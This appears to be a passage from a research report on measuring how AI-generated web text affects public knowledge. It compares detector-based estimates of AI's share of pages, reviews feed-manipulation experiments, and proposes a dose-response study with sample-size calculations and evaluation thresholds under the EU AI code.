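False positives probably explain little of this figure. The researchers tested the detector on only 20 human texts in each length band, and a perfect score on 20 texts is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 14%. But the samples from before ChatGPT's launch are a better test, and the detector flagged almost nothing in them. Visokay and colleagues also ran a later version of Pangram on 20,100 pages from before 2022, and it flagged two.

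The meaning of the 35% is less clear because it includes both pages that people wrote and then improved with AI and pages generated entirely by AI. Each page is also dated by its first archived copy, which can be later than its publication.

### Six beliefs about AI text

Dolezal and colleagues then tested six common beliefs about what AI text does to the web. They asked 853 American adults whether they agreed with these beliefs, showing each person only some of them. For each belief, they also checked whether AI's share of each monthly sample correlated with a measure of the supposed effect. An asterisk marks a statistically significant correlation.

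| Belief about the effect of AI text | What the researchers measured | Respondents who agreed | Correlation with AI's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The range of ideas shrinks | Similarity in meaning between pages | 60.9% | 0.47* |
| False information becomes more frequent | Share of checked claims that evidence refuted | Most | −0.19 |
| Writing becomes artificially cheerful | Share of pages with a positive tone | 72.0% | 0.56* |
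| Articles link to fewer sources | Links per 1,000 words | 69.9% | −0.12 |
| Text becomes longer and emptier | How far a computer can compress the text | 60.7% | −0.02 |
| Individual styles disappear | Overlap in three-character sequences | 83.0% | 0.24 |

The published responses on false information add up to more than 100%, so the table gives no figure for them.

Both significant results survive a correction for running six tests. In the first, AI pages had an average similarity score of 0.070, compared with 0.053 for other pages, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. That is a third higher, but both scores are close to zero because two random web pages usually have little in common. The measure also can't distinguish pages that share a topic from pages that share an opinion. Dolezal and colleagues suggest that the range of acceptable opinion online may be narrowing, which goes beyond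 this evidence. A test of the narrowing that Peterson modelled would compare pages that answer the same question.

The accuracy result has attracted the most interest because it contradicts what most respondents believed. To get it, the researchers had a language model pick out up to five checkable claims per page, then paid 50 people to look for evidence. Each person checked the claims from five articles, so the check covered at most 250 articles. That averages fewer than eight articles a month, and no more than about 38 claims a month.

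Thirty-eight claims a month are too few to detect a moderate change. Suppose that 5% of claims on human-written pages are false and that the rate on AI pages is twice as high. As AI's share of pages grew steadily from zero to 35%, the overall error rate would rise from 5% to 6.75%, but chance alone would typically move the monthly figure by 3.5 points. The expected correlation between AI's share and the error rate would be about 0.14, and with 33 months of data it would have to exceed about 0.34 to be significant. The study would therefore probably have missed a doubling of the error rate on AI pages.

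The study also counted a claim as an error only if evidence refuted it. Claims about an invented product, like the smart wristband that several AI assistants treated as real, could easily fall under "not enough evidence". An accurate story with a slanted headline would not count as an error either. The result is reasonable evidence against a collapse in the accuracy of new English-language pages, but not against a smaller decline.

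### What a monthly correlation can't show

AI's share of new pages climbed for most of the study, so it would correlate with almost anything else that rose or fell steadily over the same years. If the Internet Archive had gradually collected more online shops, for instance, the average page would have become more cheerful even if AI had no effect on tone.

Comparing pages directly gives somewhat stronger evidence. AI pages had an average positivity score of 0.70, against 0.34 for other pages. But this gap may arise because shops use AI more than other sites do and write more cheerfully even without it. Researchers could check this by comparing AI and human-written pages of the same kind from the same month.

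Another difference is that survey respondents said whether they were *encountering* false information more often, while the web samples recorded what sites published. Someone who gets news from a feed could correctly report seeing more falsehoods even if the average new page is as accurate as ever. But some answers may reflect attitudes to AI rather than experience of the web, since people who rarely used AI were more likely to agree with the six statements than regular users (88% against 76%, excluding neutral answers).

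### New pages, existing pages and pages people read

Other estimates of AI's share look contradictory, partly because they count different pages. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) covers about 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl. Visokay and colleagues used 5.1 million pages from the same archive, in all languages and dating from January 2019 to August 2026. They also corrected their results for detector errors.

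| Study | Pages counted | Share with signs of AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English-language sites, first half of 2025 | 35% |
| Pew Research Center | English-language pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | Those dated after ChatGPT's launch | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages only in English, August 2026 | 33% |

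Both Pew figures appear in Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports*. They differ because old pages stay online. If there are 1,000 old pages with no AI text and sites add 100 new ones, 35 of them AI-written, only about 3% of all pages are AI-written. The higher figure is less representative because Pew Research Center found a publication date on only 10–15% of pages.

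The gap between Pew's 10% and the 33% for pages only in English is harder to explain, because both teams used Open Pangram on Common Crawl pages a month apart. If missed pages alone explained the gap, Pew's version would have caught only about 28% of the AI pages. A stricter cut-off may explain part of it. Pew's version flagged about 1% of .com pages in 2021, according to Pew Research Center's *Signs of AI authorship are less common in .edu and .gov domains*, while Visokay and colleagues' version flagged 4.5% of English pages from before 2022. Visokay and colleagues give a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4% for the whole web, but the threefold difference between two careful teams on English pages suggests that the real uncertainty is much larger.

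The teams agree more closely on where AI text appears. Both found far more of it on .com addresses than on government or university ones. Visokay and colleagues also found that AI's share of pages with no English was only 17%, about half the figure for English. A sample restricted to English, like Dolezal and colleagues', therefore probably overstates AI's share of the whole web. It also leaves out languages with few news outlets, where a flood of AI text could do more damage. The 17% is itself uncertain, because more than half of the non-English pages were in languages for which nobody had validated the detector.

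None of these figures measures how much AI text people see. Dolezal and colleagues' method gives a blog with ten readers the same weight as a national newspaper. Visokay and colleagues used PageRank, which estimates how often someone following links at random would land on a site, as a rough substitute for readership. In August 2026, AI text was on 11.6% of pages on the sites with the highest PageRank and 27.5% of pages on those with the lowest. If 90% of visits went to sites like the highest-ranked ones and the rest went to sites like the lowest-ranked, about 13% of visits would be to pages with AI text.

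Real readers, though, arrive from search engines, apps and feeds rather than by following links at random, and Common Crawl misses most social media. Some estimates for social media come from companies that sell detectors. Hutchinson (2026), in *Can social media platforms survive the flood of AI content?*, reports Pangram's finding that 41% of long posts on LinkedIn showed signs of AI. This figure, too, is a share of posts rather than of views.

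### Scoring fact-checked items for harm

Most AI text on the web is probably harmless, so a count of pages says little about damage. Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, tried to judge the potential for harm item by item. The researchers, from the fact-checking charity Full Fact and the University of Westminster, took 112 fact-checks that Full Fact had published between January 2025 and March 2026 about content that AI might have produced. Their model asks three questions about each item:

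1. Does it give people who believe it a substantially false understanding, or is it wrong only in a detail?
2. Do enough people believe it to cause a particular kind of harm?
3. Could those people act on the belief, and might they want to?

An item also qualifies only if earlier research has linked similar claims to similar harm. The researchers judged 94 of the 112 items to be substantially false or misleading, but found that only 46 could have specific consequences. One of the 46 was a deepfake of a health expert promoting menopause supplements. The other 66 items failed for the following reasons.

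| Reason | Items | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong only in a detail | 17 | A fake picture of Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro in US custody, where he really was |
| Acting on it would do no harm | 19 | A sports car left untouched by the Los Angeles fires |
| Too few people believed it | 24 | A cruise ship dumping sewage |
| Believers could not or would not act | 6 | A hurricane video that convinced people far from the storm's path |

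View counts were a poor guide to potential harm. Of the 22 items with at least a million views, more than half had little or no potential for specific consequences. The cruise ship video had 1.8 million views, but most comments called it fake. A fake video of a Conservative MP joining a rival party had only about 2,000 views, but it came up at Prime Minister's Questions in Parliament.

The 112 items can't show how common harmful AI content is, because Full Fact picks claims that seem worth checking and tends to publish the checks that find something false. Suppose 10,000 AI fakes are circulating and 200 of them could do harm. If fact-checkers cover half of the harmful ones and 1% of the others, they will publish 198 checks. About half of these will concern harmful fakes, even though only 2% of the fakes in circulation are harmful. The rise in AI's share of Full Fact's output, from 8% to 24%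 in about a year, is hard to interpret for the same reason. There may be more AI fakes, or fact-checkers may have become more interested in them.

The scores also describe potential rather than actual harm, as Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues make clear. They judged belief partly from audience responses, and people who comment may be more sceptical or more credulous than those who just watch. Full Fact was certain that AI was involved in only 33 of the 112 cases. Without a comparison group, the scores don't show whether AI fakes are more dangerous than other falsehoods. The researchers could find out by scoring the other three-quarters of Full Fact's checks from the same months.

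### Natural experiments

A *natural experiment* uses an event that changes some people's exposure but not other people's, for reasons that have nothing to do with the outcome. Researchers then compare how the two groups changed:

*effect = change in the affected group − change in the unaffected group*

Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues cite an example from before generative AI. Many people in Merseyside, the area around Liverpool, stopped buying *The Sun* after its false reports about the 1989 Hillsborough football disaster. Florian Foos and Daniel Bischof compared attitudes there with those elsewhere in England over three decades. They found that the boycott of this strongly Eurosceptic newspaper had made people more favourable to the EU. Years of articles can add up to a measurable effect even if no single article has one.

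The comparison works only if both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. ChatGPT's launch is a poor natural experiment because it reached most of the world at once. AI text has since spread about twice as fast on English pages as on pages with no English, but English speakers also had different elections and news, so a gap between the groups could have many causes. Italy's regulator had ChatGPT blocked for about a month in 2023, but the AI text already online stayed up, so a study of the block could measure the effect of losing a writing tool but not the effect of removing AI text from the web.

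Staggered changes to platforms are more promising. Suppose a platform introduced a button for reporting low-quality AI content, like LinkedIn's, in some countries a year before others. If the share of users who could answer factual questions about recent news rose from 60% to 66% in the countries with the button and from 60% to 62% in the others, the button's effect would be 4 points. Researchers could attribute the gain to a reduction in AI content only if users had not also reported a lot of poor human writing.

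### Repeated surveys and platform data

Surveys that ask the public to judge new true and false items every year could show whether people are getting worse at telling them apart, which questions about trust alone can't do. But there is no archive of people's past judgments like the one for web pages, so a series that starts now would measure change only in a population that has already lived with generative AI for four years.

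Lai and colleagues suggest pairing surveys with data on what people are judging. For science, researchers could track how many papers journals reject or retract, and ask the public how reliable it thinks papers are. Comparing the two would show whether public confidence rises and falls with the papers' reliability, but it would not show whether AI was responsible for any change unless researchers could also tell which papers AI had helped to write.

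Platforms could supply much of the missing information, because they know which accounts saw which items. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues had only incomplete data and say their audience figures are almost certainly too low. They want the UK government to set up secure access for independent researchers. Researchers could then count views instead of pages, as Allen, Watts and Rand did with Facebook's data on vaccine headlines.

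AI companies could help with detection. Google puts an invisible watermark called SynthID in images and video from its models, and in 13 of the 112 cases this was the only way to find a Google watermark. A platform that could read every company's watermarks could measure exposure to content from their models without guessing from style. It would still miss content from open models that anyone can run without a watermark.

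Even complete records would show only a correlation between seeing AI content and being misinformed. To test whether AI content is the cause, a platform would have to reduce it in the feeds of randomly chosen users or communities and compare them with the rest. Choosing whole communities would limit spillover between the two groups.

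## How to design an evaluation that tests volume

Researchers have already changed real people's feeds at random, sometimes for months, and measured the effects. The experiments below tried out most of the parts needed to test a growing volume of AI-generated content, though none of them ran that test.

### Experiments that changed what people see

A browser extension can reorder, remove or add posts before a page appears, so researchers can change someone's feed without the platform's help. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used one on X with 1,256 Americans during the 2024 election campaign (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025). Participants saw their normal feeds for three days. For the next week, the extension changed how many politically hostile or antidemocratic posts some of them saw.

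Participants who saw 91% fewer of these posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than a control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw 23% more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. The effects were similar in size, but such posts had made up 10.6% of the average feed, so the cut removed about ten percentage points while the increase added only two or three. Adding hostile posts may therefore have a larger effect per post than removing them. But both estimates were imprecise, the added posts agreed with the participants' own politics, and two doses tested on separate samples can't establish the shape of a dose-response curve.

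*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to change the feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months. Five new ranking systems, taken together, lowered an index of hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations. One of the five added posts from 95 credible news sources, up to 15% of the feed, but had no significant effect on knowledge of the news. Months of extra junk might likewise have no detectable effect. However, the extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones, and only 3,739 people answered the final survey.

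Other researchers have tested the effect of taking people off a whole platform. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They paid 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay off it for one week. Leaving Facebook reduced people's ability to tell recent news events from invented ones by 0.098 standard deviations, a little under a fifth of the gap between graduates and non-graduates.

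*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* describes an experiment that removed political adverts from the feeds of randomly chosen users for six weeks. Removing the adverts had no detectable effect on political knowledge in samples of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. A platform could remove AI-generated posts in the same way.

The closest precedent for randomising whole groups is a much smaller experiment, *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (Møller, Romero and colleagues, 2025), which put 680 Americans into discussion groups of five. Each group had either no AI or one of four AI writing tools for three ten-minute discussions. All four tools made comments longer. In groups with a chat assistant or AI conversation starters, people rated one another's comments as less informative and lower in quality. Møller and colleagues conclude that AI also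 worsened the conversation for people who did not use it. But everyone in a group had the same tool and chose whether to use it, so the experiment did not randomly assign who used AI.

The table includes the earlier experiment by Altay and colleagues that varied the share of false headlines.

| Study | Several doses | Whole groups randomised | Lasted a week or more | Tested knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
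| Altay and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| Piccardi and colleagues | One increase, one cut | No | Yes | No |
| Stray and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Allcott and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Møller and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No |

### A proposed experiment

The following proposed design combines all four features, and its numbers are illustrative. Groups of 50 people agree to follow a few topics through a study app. The topics should be real, so that researchers can test what people learn, but harmless, such as a space mission or the rebuilding of a museum.

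1. For one week, everyone sees ordinary posts and takes a first set of tests.
2. The researchers randomly assign each group a dose. AI-generated items make up 0%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 75% of its feeds for four weeks. Every feed stays at 40 items a day, so generated items displace others, as they would for a reader with limited time.
3. In each group with a dose above zero, ten randomly chosen members keep an ordinary feed.
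4. A further set of groups gets feeds in which half the items are poor human-written posts, about as accurate as the generated ones. If these do equal harm, the cause is the volume of poor material rather than its AI authorship.
5. Members can discuss what they read, open sources, search for more information or stop using the app.
6. Everyone takes the tests again after the four weeks, and once more a month later with new items.

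| Outcome | Measure |
| --- | --- |
| Discernment | d′ and c, using the same true and false items for every group |
| Belief in true items | Average probability that people give to true items |
| Checking | Number of sources opened and searches made each day |
| Knowledge | A quiz on the main events, including some that the generated items did not mention |
| Withdrawal | Days without opening the app, and whether people follow the subject elsewhere |

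Withdrawal is an outcome, but it can also bias the other measurements, because the most exhausted people may skip the final tests. Researchers should therefore pay people for taking the tests whether or not they kept using the app.

The app should not label the generated items unless the researchers want to test the effect of labels. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) cites work by Pawelczyk and colleagues in which labelling some content as AI-generated made nearby unlabelled content seem more authentic. Labels could therefore change people's trust in the true items the experiment is meant to track.

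The same design would work for search. Each group would use a search engine covering a closed collection of pages, and the researchers would vary the share of AI-generated pages in the results. This would suit questions about how people check claims, because people who search have already decided to look something up.

### Why several doses are necessary

Suppose an experiment tests only 0% and 50%, and finds that knowledge is 0.05 standard deviations lower at 50%. Both curves below fit that result.

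| Generated share of the feed | Loss if harm levels off early | Loss if harm starts late |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.04 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.05 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 75% | 0.05 | 0.12 |

A platform that cut the generated share from 50% to 25% would recover none of the loss under the first curve and all of it under the second. If the share were still rising, most of the damage would already have happened under the first curve, but most of it could still be prevented under the second.

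### How groups reveal spillover

The ten members who keep ordinary feeds let researchers measure harm to people the flood did not reach directly. The table shows invented quiz scores for three doses.

| Generated share of flooded feeds | Members with flooded feeds | Members with ordinary feeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | None | 70% |
| 25% | 64% | 68% |
| 75% | 58% | 62% |

Comparing people within the same group gives a difference of 4 points at both doses, which suggests that tripling the dose had no effect. Comparing them with the groups that had no generated items correctly shows that the higher dose did more harm. The average loss across the group was 11.2 points at the 75% dose and 5.2 at the 25% dose. At the 75% dose, members with flooded feeds lost 12 points. The others lost 8, presumably because they talked to members who knew less.

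If all 50 members had flooded feeds, researchers could measure the total loss but not separate the direct effect from the spillover. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) makes this point about networks divided into separate clusters, where each person receives the same treatment as their neighbours.

A related method, the *random saturation design*, varies the share of people in each group who receive the treatment. *The Network Propensity Score* (2022) explains that each group is randomly assigned a probability between 0 and 1, and each member then has that chance of being treated. This design would suit a study comparing a campaign that reaches half of a town with one that reaches a tenth.

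*Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) argues that simple randomisation of individuals can be enough, because chance alone gives some groups more treated members than others. That works well for households of three. But if each person has an even chance of treatment, nearly all groups of 50 would have between 18 and 32 treated members, so researchers would learn almost nothing about what happens when AI-generated content reaches almost no one in a group or almost everyone.

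None of these designs works if the groups influence one another. *Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference* (2022) notes that effects can cross from one cluster to another. Closed groups of strangers would limit such effects better than real towns. But people probably trust strangers less than their neighbours, so the experiment could underestimate spillover.

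### How many people it would take

For two groups of equal size, the usual formula is:

*people per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (difference in standard deviations)²*

An *arm* is everyone assigned to the same condition. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists. For a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, the formula gives about 6,300 people per arm.

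Members of the same group see similar posts and talk to each other, so, like the connected voices in a crowd, they count as fewer independent people. The same correction applies here, and it multiplies the sample by:

*1 + (group size − 1) × intraclass correlation*

The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between groups. With groups of 50 and a correlation of 0.02, the required sample size is multiplied by 1.98, so each arm needs about 12,400 people, or 249 groups.

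The proposed experiment has six arms, including the one with human-written posts, so it would need about 75,000 people, nearly four times the Facebook sample in the deactivation study. Spillover would be harder to detect because only ten people in each flooded group have ordinary feeds. With 249 groups per arm, researchers could reliably detect spillover of about 0.07 standard deviations or more.

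A less sensitive test, designed to detect a difference of 0.1 instead of 0.05, would need a quarter as many people, or about 3,100 per arm. Larger groups would increase the number needed. With 500 people in each group and the same correlation, detecting a difference of 0.05 would take about 69,000 people per arm, which makes randomising whole towns very expensive.

### What Google DeepMind proposes and the EU requires

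Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, consider how to assess AI agents that search for, produce and publish information. They suggest three ways of measuring an agent's impact on the wider information ecosystem:

- Before release, developers could simulate a social network of AI agents and see, for example, whether the agents notice and correct an attempt to delete evidence of a historical event.
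- Researchers could follow users over a long period.
- They could also analyse real-world data to see whether a new agent affects the health of knowledge repositories.

These are research directions rather than finished tests, and the paper gives no sample sizes or pass marks. Marchal and colleagues call measuring collective epistemic health "an open problem". They add that a loss of thinking skills may take years to appear, and that AI may change so fast that a long study no longer describes the systems in use. The proposed experiment could also become outdated in this way, but it would measure people's knowledge rather than simulated agents' behaviour.

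The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives companies a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess every model the chapter covers for four risks, including harmful manipulation. The code defines this as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or important decision-makers.

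That definition is broader than the Google DeepMind level that covers direct interactions with a model, and it could include a coordinated campaign of ten thousand posts. But the word "strategic" probably excludes a flood of content from websites run only for advertising income, even if readers end up just as confused. That flood might still count under the code's general category of risks to society as a whole, which companies must also consider.

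Signatories to the code must evaluate their models, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and keep monitoring after release. The code lists simulations and studies with human participants among the possible methods, and large samples and statistical power among the signs of a sound evaluation, but it does not require an experiment on volume. For manipulation, companies must also define risk levels by a model's capabilities, although they may add other measures. Defining risk by capability suits persuasion better than volume, because the harm from large volumes of content depends heavily on who publishes it and which platforms spread it.

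### Attributing harm to one model

A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much harm the release would add:

*added harm = harm if the model is available − harm if it is not*

If operators could produce nearly the same flood with another model, the two terms are almost equal. Suppose a flood from the new model lowers knowledge by 0.06 standard deviations, and the same budget spent on a freely downloadable model lowers it by 0.05. The new model then adds only 0.01. Detecting a difference that small would take 25 times as many people as detecting 0.05, or about 157,000 per arm even without groups.

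If ten companies have similar models, each can correctly say that withdrawing its own would change almost nothing, even though the public still loses 0.05. The EU code has a similar problem. It lets a company treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" if, among other conditions, the model scores no higher than an accepted reference model on relevant tests. That comparison can show that a new model adds little danger, but not that the existing total is acceptable.

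One way around this is to split the work between researchers and companies. Researchers could measure the dose-response curve for floods in general and publish it. Each company would then measure only how its own model changes the dose: what a usable post costs, how often the model refuses to help, and how many posts get past a platform's filters. If $1,000 filled 25% of a test feed with an existing model's posts and 40% with the new model's, the company could read the difference in harm from the shared curve. The EU code already has companies gather "model-independent information", and a shared curve would fit that description. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment every year or two, because better-written posts could change the curve.

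After release, investigators need to know which model produced a piece of content. Marchal and colleagues say that watermarks such as SynthID are necessary but not sufficient, and suggest adding secure credentials that identify an AI agent, its developer and the person who authorised it. They acknowledge that these credentials could also be used for surveillance. Operators who use open models could leave the credentials out.

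### One index or several results

An *index* combines several outcomes into one number. This simplifies decisions and can help detect a small harm that affects every outcome in the same direction. But changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the index, as the Facebook deactivation results show.

| Effect of leaving Facebook | Standard deviations |
| --- | --- |
| Knowledge of news events | −0.098 |
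| Telling true statements from circulating misinformation | +0.042 |
| Overall index, which also includes candidates' policies | −0.033 |

Only the fall in news knowledge was statistically significant after Allcott and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. Someone who saw only the index would conclude that leaving Facebook made no clear difference. The separate results suggest that people knew less about the news and may also have believed less misinformation, a trade-off that a single number can't show.

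Choosing the weights for an index is also difficult. Counting a lost fact and a lost habit of checking equally is a value judgement, even if the result looks like a neutral average. For some outcomes, it is unclear whether a change is good or bad. People may check less, for example, because they trust what they read or because they have given up.

Reporting outcomes separately increases the risk of false alarms because it requires more tests. With five independent outcomes and no real effect, there is a 23% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level. Requiring significance at the 1% level for each outcome would lower that chance to about 5%, but would raise the required sample from 12,400 to about 18,500 people per arm. The larger sample seems worthwhile because the harms differ in kind and call for different remedies. Researchers could still publish a combined index beside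 the separate results, provided they fix its weights before they see the data.

### What should trigger action

The threshold should be a minimum size of loss, measured at a volume of AI-generated content that people could realistically encounter. Statistical significance is a poor threshold because a large enough experiment can detect a harm too small to matter.

A loss of 0.05 standard deviations is negligible for one person, at about a tenth of the gap in news knowledge between graduates and non-graduates in the deactivation study. But if half of a country's 50 million adults know enough to pass a certain quiz, a loss of that size across all of them would reduce the share to 48%, which is a million fewer people.

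An experiment just large enough to detect a loss of 0.05 can't show whether the loss exceeds 0.05. Its 95% interval would extend about 0.035 on either side of the estimate, so an estimate of 0.06 would be compatible with a loss anywhere from 0.025 to 0.095. Those who set the threshold must therefore also decide how to treat uncertain results. They could require action only if the whole interval lies above the threshold or, more cautiously, unless the whole interval lies below it. The EU code leans towards caution by requiring companies to add a safety margin for uncertainty in their assessments.

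It is also unclear who should set the threshold. Marchal and colleagues want public stakeholders to set thresholds for trustworthy systems, through processes that include experts, educators and community representatives. Under the EU code, companies define and justify their own risk levels. MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* criticised an earlier draft for giving companies wide discretion over whether the threshold for election manipulation had been reached, and the final text still gives them considerable discretion. A company that both sets the threshold and runs the test has an interest in a high threshold and a small sample.

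### Protecting participants

An experiment that detects harm to people's knowledge will leave some participants worse informed, at least for a while. In the X experiment, participants who saw more hostile posts reported about 5 points more anger and 4 points more sadness on a 100-point scale while using their feeds, although neither effect was significant in the survey taken afterwards.

Using harmless topics removes the most serious risk, since a false belief about a museum is unlikely to injure anyone. But people may check claims less when little is at stake, so the results might not apply to a warning about drinking water. Researchers could also decide in advance how large a loss they will accept, and stop the experiment if an early test shows a larger one.

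Participants have to know that some posts may be inaccurate, but warning only the flooded groups would make them more suspicious than the others, so everyone should get the same warning. At the end, the researchers should reveal the doses and correct each false claim. The later test would then measure whether the corrections worked, but not how long the harm lasts without them. If an ethics committee agreed, the researchers could measure that too by leaving a random subset of the harmless false claims uncorrected until after the later test.

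Because of spillover, these experiments, unlike ordinary ones, could affect people who never agreed to take part. This is a strong reason to run them in closed groups where everyone has consented, rather than in real towns. Removing AI-generated posts from real feeds would be safer still, but it can test only volumes up to what people already see.

### The case for leaving this to platforms and public bodies

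The experiment probably shouldn't be part of a company's pre-release tests. A trial with 75,000 people would take about nine weeks, plus time for recruitment, while the EU code suggests that 20 business days is enough for most evaluations. The result would apply to large volumes of content in general rather than to the company's model. Each company would also have to repeat the same expensive study.

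Pre-release tests would also miss many sources of mass-produced AI content, because operators can use older or smaller models. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the code's chairs say they expected only about 5 to 15 companies to have obligations for the most advanced models.

Platforms are much better placed to run the human experiment. They know what people see on their phones as well as on their computers, and they can change a feed for a whole community at once. Stray and colleagues say their design could not estimate the effect of changing everyone's feed, which would also alter what people post. Public bodies could pay for the parts that no platform has a reason to fund, such as tests of what people know and follow-up surveys of those who leave.

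This plan's weakness is that a platform may not want to know the result, or may not publish it. The 2020 election studies partly solved this problem. Meta's researchers took part, but the lead academics had the final say on the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication. The studies still depended on Meta's willingness to take part. A regulator that could require access would make such experiments possible on platforms that would otherwise refuse.

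AI companies would keep a smaller task that they can finish before release. They would measure how much cheaper their model makes it to produce a flood of content, and how well their safeguards limit that flood. These measurements are most useful for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't withdraw them if a later experiment finds harm.
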